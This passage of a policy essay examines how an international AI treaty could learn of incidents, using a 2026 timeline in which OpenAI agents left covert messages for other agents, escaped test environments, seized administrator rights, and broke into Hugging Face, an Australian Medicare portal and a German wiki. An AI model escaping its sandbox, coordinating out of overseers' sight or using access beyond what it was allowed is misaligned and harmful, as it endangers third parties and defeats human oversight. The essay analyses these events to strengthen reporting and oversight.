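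The Astra case is also evidence that companies don't always hide such results, since OpenAI announced one that invited more scrutiny. But it did so after its models had caused it public embarrassment, and outsiders have no list of the times a company looked at similar evidence and decided that a model fell short of the trigger.

Even after a company declares that a model has reached a threshold, it can still interpret what its framework then requires. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was mainly about what OpenAI's own framework required of a model at that level (Fortune (2026)). The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A treaty that relied on companies' own frameworks would let the developer write the rule, apply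 it and interpret it when challenged.

### When would a body have learned of the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach shows how long a developer can have relevant information before anyone outside hears of it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Artifactory is a program that supplied software to the isolated computers on which OpenAI tested its agents.

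| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in Artifactory for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory fails |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt Artifactory, and agents get back onto the internet |
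| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

If a treaty had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, an international body could have learned of one in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But the employees who saw the activity would have had to recognise its importance and pass the information on. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

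A duty to report harm to others would have produced a report from OpenAI on 20 July at the earliest, and even that depended partly on the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face could have alerted an international body by 16 July. Its announcement that day described an "agentic attacker", according to KQED, but it did not know whose agents they were.

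The laws in force might not have required any report of the Hugging Face breach. California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives developers fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach fell under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

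An early report can also mislead. In its first statement, which it called preliminary, OpenAI said that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment" (OpenAI (2026)). Only the August report revealed that agents had been escaping from their test environments since May. An international body would therefore need the right to ask further questions after receiving a notice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

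Australia heard about its case much later. In June or on 18 July, an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's report came on 10 September, 54 days after the break-in if it happened on 18 July, or more than ten weeks after if it happened in June.

On 28 July OpenAI had said that its review was finding a small number of cases where models had used exposed credentials on other services, and that it would notify the owners directly. It did not name any Australian service in that update. OpenAI may not have found the Medicare access until it went through old records, or it may have known earlier and taken time to check. These explanations call for different remedies, because a stricter reporting deadline would not help if the company hadn't noticed the access.

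An international body would have learned of the agent on 10 September at the earliest, unless Australia's own security staff had detected it. OpenAI or the Australian or American government would have had to tell the body, and the channel between Washington and Beijing would not have required either country to do so. If the June date is right, a prompt report could have warned other organisations before the attack on Hugging Face.

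### Can the company or the state withhold it?

A company with a duty to report incidents can avoid reporting one by failing to look for it or by judging that it falls below the threshold. Fines deter deliberate concealment only if someone else is likely to find out. In the German case, agents took over a wiki, and outside researchers discovered the takeover before OpenAI or European officials did. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission.

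Better rules could close some gaps by covering internal models, including escapes that injure nobody, and starting the reporting period when any employee first sees the problem. The European Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which gives companies less reason to stay silent. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

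The state can still withhold a report from an international body. According to CounselStack's copy of SB 53, California's officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and national security. The law doesn't list any foreign government or international body as a recipient, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require the company to notify the international body at the same time as its own government.

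SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face breach, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

**Whistleblower channels.** An employee can report what a company wants to hide, and in the Hugging Face case a team knew some of the facts in May. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and its reporting channel is also open to members of the public (*SB 53*). A company can limit leaks by telling few people about a project. A state can also classify the project and prosecute anyone who talks, so these channels are weakest when a government runs the dangerous project. The channels also depend on people understanding what they have seen, which OpenAI's staff apparently did not at the time.

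**Evaluators placed inside companies.** An evaluator who works in the laboratory and can read its records doesn't have to wait for the company to report. How much the evaluator can investigate depends largely on who sets the terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to investigate the agents' conduct. But it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included the attack but not the sighting in late May or the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July. The two organisations still published a 91-page analysis.

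A company can withhold much less from an evaluator who has permanent access to all training and test records, including those of internal models. The evaluator must also be free to contact the international body without the company's approval. And the company must not be able to end the contract after an unwelcome finding, or it could remove an evaluator much as the United States forced out Bustani. The host government can still refuse foreign evaluators a visa or classify what they find.

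Access to records may not be enough if nobody can read them all. About 1,200 agents found the message board in July, and OpenAI reconstructed their actions only after a long investigation that relied on software to search the agents' written reasoning. An evaluator would need similar tools, preferably ones the company had not built.

**National testing institutes.** A public institute can run its own tests, as the British AI Security Institute did on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. If access is voluntary, a company can withhold a model or hand it over late, and an institute is unlikely to ask for an internal prototype it has never heard of. The EU's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model, has the same limitation. A law can give an institute the right to test every model above a compute threshold, including unreleased ones. The company then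 can't easily withhold a result, but the home government controls whether other countries see it.

None of the four remedies passes the test against both the company and the state. Evaluators appointed and paid by an international body come closest for companies. For a secret government project, there may be no substitute for foreign intelligence and defectors. A treaty should therefore accept evidence from many sources, including victims, and not depend on a report from the developer's own government.

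### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, including the risk that someone steals a model. A detailed report can also teach attackers how to repeat a break-in. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and the company needed to tell the manufacturer before describing the flaw publicly. Early findings may also be wrong, and lawyers worry that a victim will use them in court.

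Governments want to protect their intelligence sources and the military uses of AI, and a prosecutor may not want to warn a suspect. Information can also leak through the international body itself. IMF officials told Stone that they withheld negotiating instructions from the Board because its members could not promise to hide the staff's final offer from the borrower. Representatives of states that compete over AI would have even more reason to pass a rival's secrets to their own governments.

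These are good reasons to withhold technical details, but much weaker reasons to hide that an incident took place. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it and published the full account five weeks later. A treaty could require a similar sequence. Within a day of discovery, the developer would tell the international body which country was affected and whether the agents were still active. It would provide the details once the manufacturer had repaired the flaw, and only a small group of inspectors would see the most sensitive ones.
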